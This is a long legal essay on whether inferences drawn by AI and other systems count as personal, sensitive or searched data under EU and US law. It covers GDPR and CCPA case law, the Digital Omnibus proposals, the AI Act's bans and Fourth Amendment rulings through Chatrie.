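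Article 3 of the European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive makes it lawful to acquire a secret by independent discovery, or by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that has been "made available to the public" or is lawfully in the acquirer's possession. An acquirer who relies on possession must be free of any valid legal duty that limits such study. Under Recital 16, a contract may forbid reverse engineering, but national law can limit such contracts. A European court would therefore have to decide whether a model that anyone can use through a website has been made available to the public. If it has, the terms of service may not be enough to make distillation unlawful under the directive.

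Under Articles 3 and 4, a method that the directive does not list is judged by whether it fits "honest commercial practices". That standard resembles the one in *Christopher*, and it can change as business practices change. If most companies start running their competitors' public filings through an AI system, a court will find it hard to call the practice dishonest. Large-scale distillation through false accounts would be easier to condemn, even if it became common.

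## Does an inference about a person count as that person's data?

A company owes a rival nothing for working out its secret by honest means, but if it works out something about a person, it may have to give that person a copy of the conclusion, explain it and perhaps delete it, even if every input was public. In the European Union, these duties depend on whether the conclusion is the person's personal data. The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. That definition does not exclude inferences, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has had to decide when a conclusion relates to someone and who must be able to identify them.

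### The residence permits and the exam script

The CJEU's *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014) concerned three people who had applied for Dutch residence permits. A case officer could write an internal document, called a minute, that set out facts about an applicant and explained how the law applied to them. The ministry gave out minutes on request until 2009, when it stopped partly because applicants often misread the legal analysis and officers had started to write less down. The three applicants argued that the minutes were their personal data.

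The Court agreed only in part. Details such as an applicant's name, religion and ethnicity were personal data wherever they appeared in the minute, but the legal analysis was not. The Court regarded the analysis as information about how the authority had applied the law. It also reasoned that the right of access exists so that people can check data about them and have errors fixed, which an applicant cannot do with a legal analysis. Access to the analysis would instead serve the openness of government.

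Read broadly, this would exclude most inferences from personal data, since a credit score is also an organization's assessment of facts about someone. The CJEU's *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017) made the broad reading hard to defend. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam, asked the examining body for all the data it held on him. It sent him some documents but not his exam script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. The definition of personal data covers opinions and assessments as long as their "content, purpose or effect" links them to the person. The comments assessed Nowak's knowledge, the examiner wrote them to record that assessment, and they could affect his career. They were also the examiner's personal data, because the same information can relate to several people.

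The Court did not overrule *YS*, and the two cases are hard to reconcile. An officer's view of whether a refugee qualifies for protection seems as much about the refugee as an examiner's remark is about the candidate. The best explanation is probably that the officer was interpreting a statute, while the examiner was judging a person. An AI system's inference that the man with the Tuesday photographs has a disease is also a judgment about a person. It is true or false, and he can check it, so it is almost certainly his personal data once someone links it to him. It is less clear how a court would treat a conclusion that mixes fact and law, such as a software rating that an asylum seeker's story is not credible.

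### Who must be able to identify the person?

A conclusion about an unnamed account raises a different problem, which the CJEU addressed in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. According to Burton's *Rethinking Personal Data*, the Board received more than 23,000 comments, gave each a code, and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte without the key linking codes to names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

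According to the Court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (CJEU, 2025), a personal opinion is necessarily linked to its author, so the EDPS did not need to examine the content, purpose or effect of the comments. This reasoning helps people who express opinions, but not people who are the subject of an inference. The man did not write the guess about his health, so he still has to rely on the test in *Nowak*.

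The Court also held that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone who holds them. They were personal data for the Board, which had the key, but might not be for Deloitte if it had no reasonable means of identifying the commenters. The Board still had to tell the commenters about Deloitte, because that duty arose when it collected their comments. The Court sent the case back to the EU's General Court. The European Commission has since proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus.

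Under this test, a fund might hold no personal data if its system records only that a certain forum account probably belongs to someone with the disease. Burton points out that if someone asks such a company for their data, it cannot tell whether it has any and may have no duty to reply.

Better AI systems make this position harder to defend, because whether a means of identification is reasonable depends on cost, time and the available technology. Lermen and colleagues found that an AI agent can already identify some forum users for a few dollars each. A company that could do the same would struggle to argue that identification was impractical. It could still argue that it was unlikely to try, for example because it had banned its staff from doing so. But a dataset that was not personal data when the company bought it could become personal data a few years later, even if nobody had changed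 it.

### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

Even if an inference is personal data, the rights that follow may offer little protection. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Wachter and Mittelstadt, calls inferences "economy class" personal data, because people have much weaker rights to know about, correct, delete or object to them than they have for other data. The paper attributes this to the CJEU's view that data protection law governs the data used in a decision but does not ensure that the decision is accurate. Wachter and Mittelstadt thought this mattered more than whether inferences count as personal data, and they proposed a new right to reasonable inferences. Two later cases about credit scores can be used to test their explanation.

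SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. It predicts whether someone will repay a loan from how people with similar characteristics have behaved. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to give her her data and delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

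The CJEU (2023) rejected that defense. Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. The Court held that calculating a score is such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost every case when the score is too low. Otherwise, OQ could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court left the German judges to decide whether a national law authorized SCHUFA's scoring, and it did not settle how heavily a lender must rely on a score before the rule applies.

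In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. Its only explanation was that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

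The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a list of every step would be enough, because she could not use them to contest the result. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its system is too complex. If it believes an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied access in such cases, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

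### Correcting, deleting and objecting to a guess

The man with the Tuesday photographs cannot use any of these rights unless he knows about the inference. *Dun & Bradstreet* confirms that the GDPR's duty to notify people about data obtained from elsewhere also covers data that an organization generates itself, so the fund would normally have to tell him what kind of data it held about him. The duty has exceptions, including one for disproportionate effort, and a company that infers illnesses in secret is unlikely to comply with it.

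Correcting an inference is difficult because a probability can be sound even when the predicted outcome is wrong. Suppose a system gives the man a 70% chance of having the disease, and he is healthy. If the system is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 people with that score are healthy, so his good health does not prove the score wrong. In *Nowak*, the CJEU judged accuracy by the purpose for which the data was collected. A candidate cannot use the right of correction to change wrong answers after an exam, because the mistakes accurately show what the candidate did not know. By the same reasoning, a company could argue that the 70% figure accurately records its estimate.

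The man has a better claim if an employer drops the percentage and records him as ill. But he may then have to prove he is healthy by giving his medical records to the people he least wanted to see them. The right works better for clerical errors. The Court's examples in *Nowak* included a mix-up of two candidates' scripts and a comment that misstates what the examiner thought. A credit agency that reports one score and uses another, as Dun & Bradstreet appears to have done, has made a similar mistake.

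Deletion is easier to get but may achieve less. The Court suggested that an examining body might have to destroy scripts and comments once nobody can challenge the result. An organization can also be made to delete data it had no right to process. But if a credit agency deletes a score and keeps the formula and the customer's records, it can recalculate the same score. If the fund deletes the man's diagnosis, its system may infer it again after his next Tuesday trip.

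The right to object is more useful because it applies to the processing as well as the result. A successful objection should stop the fund from drawing the conclusion again. People can object when an organization relies on a public task or on its own legitimate interests, and the organization can continue if it shows compelling reasons. No such reasons can override an objection to direct marketing.

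Wachter and Mittelstadt's account is therefore out of date for some inferences and still accurate for others. A person whose score decides whether she gets a loan now has a right to an explanation of it, which she doesn't have for ordinary data such as her date of birth. In *SCHUFA*, the CJEU also held that any national law permitting such scoring must require suitable statistical methods and steps to reduce errors, which goes beyond checking the inputs. But these gains apply only when the inference effectively determines the decision. If a recruiter reads the man's supposed diagnosis among other notes and then rejects him, the man can still ask for a copy of it, but he probably has no right to an explanation under these rulings. His right to correct it is about as weak as it was in 2019.

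### California puts inferences in the statute

California's legislature avoided the European argument about definitions by listing inferences as personal information in the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, if a business draws them from other listed information to create a profile of a consumer. The act did not make clear whether a business had to disclose inferences it had made itself. Bonta and Lee (2022) concluded that it did in *Opinion No. 20-303*, written for the state attorney general's office. Consumers can request these inferences whether the underlying information came from them, from another company or from public records. The statute excludes much public information from its definition of personal information, but an inference drawn entirely from such information can still qualify.

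The inference must still contribute to a profile. A shop that works out a customer's full postal code to deliver a parcel is probably not creating one. A business also does not have to reveal trade secrets, although IAPP's *California attorney general offers CCPA opinion on data inferences* (2022) notes that a business that refuses on this ground must prove its claim. In practice it may never have to, because consumers can sue under the act only over certain data breaches, so someone would have to persuade a regulator to take up a refused request. The opinion is also only advice, which courts respect but need not follow.

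Some of the act's other rights are narrower than the right to know. Holder (2020), in *What We Don't Know They Know*, argues that the statute undermines its own definition by limiting certain rights to information collected from the consumer. Holder retells a story about the retailer Target, which supposedly inferred from a teenager's shopping that she was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby clothes before her father knew. Under California's law, she could ask to see that inference. But the general right to delete covers what a business collected *from* her, which includes her purchases more clearly than it includes Target's conclusion about them.

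Newer California rules fill part of this gap. Since August 2026, data brokers, which sell information about people they have no direct relationship with, have had to process deletion requests from a single state website, and those requests also cover inferences. From January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for important decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, must give notice and explain the outcome on request. The rules on automated decisions apply only if the technology replaces human judgment or nearly does. A lender could avoid them by having an employee properly review each score, whereas under *SCHUFA* the score might still count as a decision if the employee relied on it heavily.

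The attorney general has also acted against a company whose data only implied an illness. In 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle claims that, among other things, it had shared article titles with advertisers. Some titles suggested that the reader had recently been diagnosed with an illness.

### A pattern learned from other people

The rights in Europe and California belong to individuals, but a model can learn a pattern from one group's data and apply it to someone who provided none. Solow-Niederman describes this as a shift from "your" data to "information that might be about you". Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) distinguishes the vertical relationship between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relationships among people who share relevant features. Viljoen argues that privacy law concentrates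 on the vertical relationship, although much of the value and harm of data comes from the horizontal ones.

Suppose that 1,000 volunteers in a health study regularly travel to towns with a certain kind of clinic, and 600 of them have the disease. A model trained on their records gives the man with the Tuesday photographs a 60% chance of having it. One of the sick volunteers then withdraws and has her records deleted. The developer retrains the model on the remaining 999 people, 599 of whom are sick, and the man's estimated risk falls to 59.96%. Differential privacy would have guaranteed that her withdrawal made little difference. That guarantee protects her privacy, but it also means that her withdrawal cannot keep the model from inferring his risk.

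The man has nothing to withdraw from the study. In the EU, he has rights over the 60% figure once someone links it to him, so the gap is smaller there than Solow-Niederman's account of privacy law might suggest. But the pattern is not about any identifiable person, and he has no individual right to stop the developer from learning it. He also has no such rights if an insurer uses the pattern to raise prices for a whole town without identifying anyone.

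Giving each volunteer more control would be a poor remedy. If volunteers had a veto, a single refusal could stop doctors from using the pattern to find the disease early. The man also has no obvious claim to decide what researchers may learn from other people's illnesses.

Collective refusal would have more effect, but it could make the model less accurate without stopping anyone from using it. Lowering the man's estimated risk to 50% would require 200 of the 600 sick volunteers to refuse. The model would then underestimate the risk for people like him, and an employer that rejects anyone with an estimated risk above 40% would still turn him away.

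## Are inferred sensitive traits protected like disclosed ones?

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organizations from processing data revealing a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs or trade union membership, or data concerning their health, sex life or sexual orientation. The ten exceptions include explicit consent, but not a company's legitimate interests or the need to perform a contract, which are two of the most common justifications for using ordinary personal data. An organization that relies on either justification therefore needs to know whether data "reveals" a trait that has to be inferred from it. The CJEU has ruled on this question three times since 2022, and each ruling went further than the last.

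### A spouse's name, a website visit and an order for medicine

Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of any spouse, cohabitee or partner, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, the man in the CJEU's *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022) never filed one, and the authorities sanctioned him. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that the Court held that Article 9 applied to a partner's name, which is not sensitive in itself, because readers could deduce something about the declarant's sex life or sexual orientation from it. The commission had no declaration from OT to publish, so no one had made such a deduction about him.

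The Court could have read Article 9 more narrowly, because the article covers data "revealing" some traits but "concerning" health and sexual orientation. Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?* argues that a name does not concern anyone's orientation, though it accepts that in most cultures a name more or less reveals gender, and that two spouses' names together reveal their likely sexual orientation. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court rejected the narrower reading because it would treat different types of sensitive data differently and would not fit the GDPR as a whole.

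In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), Meta had used features such as the "Like" button to collect data about what Facebook users did on other companies' sites, and had linked it to their accounts. Germany's competition authority had ordered it to stop doing so without consent. A visit to a gay dating site or a political party's page can reveal something sensitive even if the visitor types nothing. The CJEU held that collecting and linking such visits falls under Article 9 if it allows a sensitive trait to be revealed, whether the trait is the user's or someone else's. The Court said this applies even if the information is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to get it.

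In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued to stop the sales unless customers consented to the use of their data. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* lists the data at issue as the customer's name, the delivery address and the details needed to identify the medicine. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the CJEU, thought such orders supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions about anyone's health, since people also buy medicine for relatives. The CJEU disagreed and treated the orders as health data because the medicine was probably for the customer. The legal site datenrecht.ch notes that an order counts as health data even if the customer placed it for another person.

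So a trait can have full protection even if nobody has inferred it, the inference would be wrong, and the company holding the data has no interest in it. The Court has not said how probable the inference must be. The UK's data protection regulator, which is not bound by these rulings, has told organizations to ask how certain an inference is and whether they are making it deliberately.

### What the fund may do with the diagnosis

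Suppose the man with the Tuesday photographs lives in the EU. Once the fund's system records that he has the disease, that record is health data, even if it is wrong because he is healthy and goes to the town to drive his mother to the clinic. The fund can't defend itself by showing that it was studying a drug trial and had no interest in patients.

He has not consented, so the fund's best argument is the exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". He published the photographs and the question about ramps, but he never meant to publish a diagnosis. That matters because in *Meta*, the CJEU asked whether users had intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data available to the general public. In a 2024 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court held that his remark about his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion did not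 entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation obtained elsewhere. The Court has not ruled on a conclusion drawn entirely from material the person published. Still, it would be odd if someone who had said nothing about his health had less protection than someone who had mentioned his orientation to an audience.

Article 9 therefore works much more like a content rule than a source rule. It restricts the diagnosis whether the fund bought, stole or inferred it, although the exception for published data depends on where the information came from.

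The photographs are a harder case than the diagnosis. *OT* suggests that they were already sensitive data before the fund's system analysed them, because anyone with the list of clinics could have made the same inference. But the social network that stores them has probably never seen the list, and it also stores pictures that somebody could use to infer the religion, politics or illnesses of most of its other users.

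### Does this make almost all data sensitive?

Taken literally, the rulings could turn nearly every large collection of personal data into sensitive data. Surnames suggest ethnicity, grocery orders suggest religion, and an employer's list of emergency contacts contains much the same information as OT's declaration. A 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, argues that Article 9 is difficult to apply because, with AI, everything can become relevant. As with the definition of personal data, the problem grows as AI improves, even if nobody collects more data.

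Doubts about whether AI can infer sensitive traits do not narrow the rule much, because correctness doesn't matter under *Meta*. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argued that many such inferences are not knowledge of the trait. That is a good reason not to trust a model that diagnoses depression from the colors in a photograph, but the model's output about a named person can still be health data.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank with corporate members, argues in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) that the broad reading gives people no stronger protection and uses up compliance effort that companies should spend on serious risks. CIPL would make the extra protection depend on actual use, intent and risk of harm, which it says matters for health care, safety and reducing bias in AI. For example, a company needs some information about ethnicity to check whether its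 hiring software disadvantages an ethnic group. CIPL's approach resembles Solove's proposal to regulate harm and risk, but CIPL would keep the sensitive categories.

European regulators once took a similar position. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, wrote in its 2020 guidance on video cameras that footage of someone wearing glasses or using a wheelchair is not sensitive data in itself, but that Article 9 applies if the operator processes the footage to deduce a sensitive trait. That test is workable, but it is hard to reconcile with the Court's later statement that the company's aim is irrelevant.

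Defenders of the broad reading answer that people are usually harmed through inference. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, writes in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) that "modern discrimination happens through inference." The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body, gives the example of a courier company that tracks its employees' work phones, notices that one employee regularly visits a health clinic at lunchtime, and records the suspected illness for use in promotion decisions. The Austrian privacy group noyb, which Schrems chairs, reports in *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025) that it has hardly ever seen a case in which data revealed a sensitive trait directly. One woman who came to noyb had lost a pregnancy that she had never mentioned online. Advertising systems had inferred the pregnancy and kept showing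 her products for a child of the age hers would have been.

These replies are persuasive about conclusions that somebody has drawn or acted on. CIPL's test would also cover the courier company and the advertisers, because they used what they inferred. The replies are less persuasive about data that merely could support an inference, such as the list of emergency contacts in a filing cabinet. The best argument for covering some of that data is *OT*. The ethics commission had no wish to know anyone's orientation, but if it publishes the names of partners, any hostile reader can work it out. A test based only on the publisher's intentions would not cover that risk.

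### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission considered siding with the critics in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that it published in November 2025. In a draft that leaked earlier that month, Article 9 covered only data that "directly reveals" a trait in relation to a specific person. According to an accompanying recital, there was usually no significant risk where someone could infer the trait only through "comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction", or where the information did not concern a particular person with certainty. As noyb pointed out, the drafters had used the CJEU's wording from *OT* to write the opposite rule. The reference to certainty would also have overridden *Lindenapotheke*.

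The change would have removed Article 9 protection from most of the information the fund's system holds about the man. Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* expected the rule to cover explicit statements such as "I am Muslim" but not a pattern of visits to a clinic. A company could also have argued that its own record of an inferred illness was not "direct". noyb complained that people who disclose an illness would get more protection than people who hide it. That is true of someone who tells an employer in confidence, but not of someone who makes the illness public, because the exception for published data would then apply.

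The Commission dropped the idea before publication. *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (Brandstätter, 2025) reported the reversal on November 19, and *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments* (Newman, 2025) quoted the EDPB's chair, Anu Talus, as "quite relieved". The published proposal would not change the definition, so the CJEU's broad reading of Article 9 remains the law.

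The published proposal would, however, have changed the definition of personal data, on which all the other rights depend. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* says the new definition would turn on whether a specific organization can identify someone by means it is likely to use. The Commission presented this as following the CJEU's judgment about the Single Resolution Board's coded comments. noyb, commenting on the leaked version, objected that it went further than the judgment, since information would not become personal data for one company just because the next recipient could identify the person. Like Burton, it also pointed out that people might have no right of access to find out whether a company holds data about them.

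In a joint opinion in February 2026, the data protection authorities (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) urged lawmakers not to adopt this change. The member states agreed and removed it from a draft dated February 20, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also left it out of the negotiating position announced on October 21 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Among business groups, DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus* (2026) had welcomed the Commission's proposal as a first step and asked for more. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, called the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction.

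The Commission has since proposed a new exception to Article 9 for sensitive data left over in the development and operation of AI systems. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the exception would apply only if the company does not aim to process such data and takes suitable precautions. The fund could not use it for a system designed to find patients, but might try to if the diagnosis were a by-product. Latvia objected, in comments the Council circulated, that the GDPR should not favor a single technology. The Council nevertheless kept a version of the exception, according to White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

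noyb's *AI* (2026) is more worried about a separate clause in the Council's text, under which companies would generally have a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". If that clause becomes law, the definition of sensitive data will matter even more, because a legitimate interest is not enough under Article 9. A narrow definition would let a developer use the Tuesday photographs under the AI clause alone. On the broad reading, it would also need an Article 9 exception, and so much training data would count as sensitive that the exception for leftovers would have to cover a large part of the internet.

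None of this is law yet. The institutions cannot start negotiating until the European Parliament agrees on its own position, which it had apparently not done by early December 2026. *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) reported that a June draft from the Parliament's civil liberties committee would have deleted several of the proposed relaxations. But members then proposed more than 1,000 amendments. noyb's *Ranking* (2026) graded the amendments from noyb's own point of view and found the center-right European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, the most eager to narrow the GDPR's scope.

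### American rules that name the inference

Some American rules come closer to what CIPL wants, because they apply when a company actually draws or uses an inference. Colorado's privacy rules, in force since 2023, define "sensitive data inferences" as conclusions that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate traits such as religion, health or sexual orientation. In one of the rules' examples, a company uses location data to infer that someone visited a mosque, and from that infers the person's religion. The company generally needs consent, but not for people over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the company deletes the inference within 24 hours of finishing the processing, shares it with nobody and uses it for nothing else.

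Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) protects health information that a company derives from other kinds of data, including "proxy, derivative, inferred, or emergent data" produced by any means, such as machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that guessed which customers were pregnant. A record of someone buying toiletries is not health data under the act, but a pregnancy score calculated from those purchases is. The act also bans using virtual boundaries around health care facilities to track visitors or send them advertisements, and it allows individuals to sue over violations.

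These rules avoid making every shopping list sensitive, but they are easier to evade. As noyb observes about advertising, a system may show baby products to people whose behavior resembles that of other buyers without listing anyone as pregnant. It is debatable whether such a system has inferred anything about a pregnant woman who sees the ads, and she would find it very hard to prove that it had.

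The man with the photographs would have a further problem in either state, because both laws exclude information that a consumer has lawfully made available to the public. He would have to argue that his diagnosis was not public even though every clue to it was. A court could well agree, but the European rules put him in a stronger position.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has no comparable statute about inferences, so it has relied on its general power over unfair practices. In January 2024 it announced an order banning the data broker X-Mode Social from selling or using data about visits to sensitive places, including medical facilities and religious organizations. According to the complaint, a clinical research company had paid X-Mode for data on groups of people around Columbus, Ohio, who had visited certain specialists' offices and then a pharmacy. This is the same kind of inference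 the fund made, but it used phone signals instead of photographs.

In December 2024 the FTC went further and accused another broker, Gravy Analytics, of unfairly selling inferences it had drawn from people's visits to places of worship and events about medical conditions. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the case against selling location data without proper consent but dissented from this charge. He argued that the FTC Act does not limit how a company analyzes lawfully acquired data or what it infers from that data, which is the logic of a source rule. The order against Gravy still stands, but such orders bind only the companies they name. Ferguson became the agency's chairman the following month, and under his view the FTC is unlikely to bring the same charge again.

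### Bans on inferring from faces and voices

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some systems because of what they infer. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system that categorizes individuals from their biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. As an example of a banned system, the Commission's guidelines describe one that guesses social media users' politics from biometric data in their photographs to send them political messages. The ban exempts the labeling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data sets and some categorization of biometric data by law enforcement.

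The act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use a webcam to detect which call center workers are angry, but it may use one to detect that a driver is falling asleep, since the act does not count fatigue as an emotion. A shop may analyze its customers' moods, subject to other rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, the ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text alone, such as software that reads employees' messages for signs of resentment. Fines for breaking either ban can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

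These bans are stricter than Article 9 in one respect, because consent does not lift them. An employee cannot make emotion recognition lawful by agreeing to it, which is sensible because it is hard to refuse an employer. The bans are narrower in most other respects. Whether they apply depends on a system's purpose, whereas a company can breach Article 9 by accident.

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines partly by their capability to infer how to produce an output. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, notes that the act does not clearly define inference and that it is uncertain whether some statistical credit scoring models qualify. The answer may depend partly on how much of the model human experts designed. The GDPR has no such threshold. If a clerk compares the man's photographs with the list of clinics and types "probably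 ill" into a database, the GDPR protects the man just as it would if an AI system had done it, but the AI Act doesn't apply. The title of Fabiano's August 2026 paper, *Inferential Capability Does Not Determine Legal Scope*, fits the GDPR well but the AI Act less well, because the act requires a capability to infer, although that capability alone doesn't bring a system under either ban.

The fund's system is an AI system under any reading of the definition, but neither ban protects the man. The system analyzed the town in his photographs, not his face, and the list of traits that biometric systems are banned from deducing does not include health.

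## How does criminal procedure treat inference and derived evidence?

Long before the AI Act, judges in disputes over police searches argued about whether inferring a fact is the same as obtaining it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause, and courts often refuse to let prosecutors use what an unlawful search turned up. This is mostly a source rule, because police may use the same fact if they learn it lawfully. Courts applying it have had to decide whether drawing a conclusion can itself be a search, and how much of the evidence from a later investigation to exclude because of an earlier unlawful search.

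### The heat from Danny Kyllo's roof

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) began when federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his Oregon home. Growing marijuana indoors typically takes high-intensity lamps. One night in 1992, the agents pointed a thermal imager at the house from the street. It showed that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm, and the agents concluded that he was using such lamps. They used the scan, tips from informants and his utility bills to get a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

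Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, thought the agents had merely reasoned from public information, because the imager had measured only heat on the outside of the building. He pointed out that anyone might notice snow melting faster on one part of a roof, and found it "quite absurd" to call the agents' thought processes a search.

Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that the scan was a search. If surveillance were lawful whenever it required an inference, he wrote, police could use radar to look through walls, since somebody has to interpret its output too. In an earlier case, officers had inferred from a radio beeper that a can of ether was inside a house, and the Court had treated the monitoring as a search. Stevens answered in a footnote that he had meant only that an inference cannot *be* a search, and Scalia replied that the majority certainly agreed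 with that.

All nine justices therefore accepted that police may draw any inferences they like from information they obtained lawfully, but they disagreed about whether measuring the heat was a lawful way to obtain it.

The majority limited its rule to technology that is "not in general public use". Stevens called this somewhat perverse, because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as a device becomes common. The limit would also make the rule a weak protection against AI, even if a court treated a language model like a thermal imager, because anyone can use a language model.

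Scalia added that police may not obtain information unlawfully just because they could have obtained it lawfully. For example, they could learn how many people are in a house by watching it for a year, but they still may not break in to count them. Federal trade secret law, as the Ninth Circuit read it in *Comet*, is more lenient toward someone who steals information that competitors could readily have worked out.

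### Tracking a car, a phone and everyone near a bank

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had trespassed on the car by attaching the device. Five justices, in two concurrences, thought the tracking itself invaded his privacy. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that following someone for so long used to be difficult and costly, so people reasonably expected that police would not record their every movement. Justice Sonia Sotomayor also worried about short-term tracking, because police could infer a great deal from even a few trips that anyone might have seen, such as visits to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer. *Carpenter v. United States: Big Data Is Different*, a law review essay, traces the Court's later reasoning to her concern about inference.

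The U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of store robberies had ordered a wireless carrier to hand over seven days of a suspect's location records without a warrant. The records placed his phone only within areas ranging from one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, so prosecutors still had to infer that he was at the robberies. The Court nevertheless held that getting the records was a search, and repeated Scalia's point that the need for an inference does not excuse the surveillance.

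Dissenting in *Carpenter v. United States*, Alito (2018) argued that the founders hated the British government's general warrants because of the means they allowed, such as officers rummaging through homes, not because they produced evidence. An order that makes a company look through its own files involves no rummaging. Alito's rule depends more purely on how information is obtained than the majority's, which depended partly on how revealing the records were.

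The U.S. Supreme Court issued its latest ruling on location searches, *Chatrie v. United States*, on June 29, 2026. In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000, and police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to find phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google gave them an hour of data on 19 unnamed users, then two hours of data on nine of those users, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

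The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and Google held it. The government had argued that such short records reveal little, since a single stop at a doctor's office does not show the reason for the visit. Justice Elena Kagan answered that people reasonably want to keep such stops private. She also wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", because an officer cannot know that in advance. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie did not own historical facts about where he had been. Alito argued that if Chatrie had written a private memoir about his crimes, police could have asked its proofreader whether he was at the credit union.

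The ruling may not help Chatrie himself. The Court left it to the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide whether the warrant was valid and whether prosecutors may use the evidence anyway because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. According to Alito, a majority of that court's judges had already accepted the good-faith argument, and he put Chatrie's chances of suppressing the evidence at "virtually zero". Google has stored this data on users' devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer such warrants.

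### Records the police already hold, or can buy

None of these decisions limits what police may infer from records they lawfully hold. Suppose a department runs an AI model over its own burglary reports and number plate readings, along with public property records, and the model infers who committed a burglary. The inference is not a search under either opinion in *Kyllo*. A defendant could argue that years of plate readings track him much as a GPS device would, but he would then be objecting to how police collected the readings, not to the model.

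Police can also get many private records without a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give a business, such as bank records or the phone numbers they dial. Alito pointed out in *Chatrie* that card payments can now show which political groups people support and whether they have seen a psychiatrist. He asked whether police need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases or Google searches. Some of Kagan's language about phone apps might protect such records, but the Court ruled only on location data. A man's card payments might let a model infer that he regularly visits a clinic. His phone's location history would also show those visits, but police would need a warrant only for the phone data.

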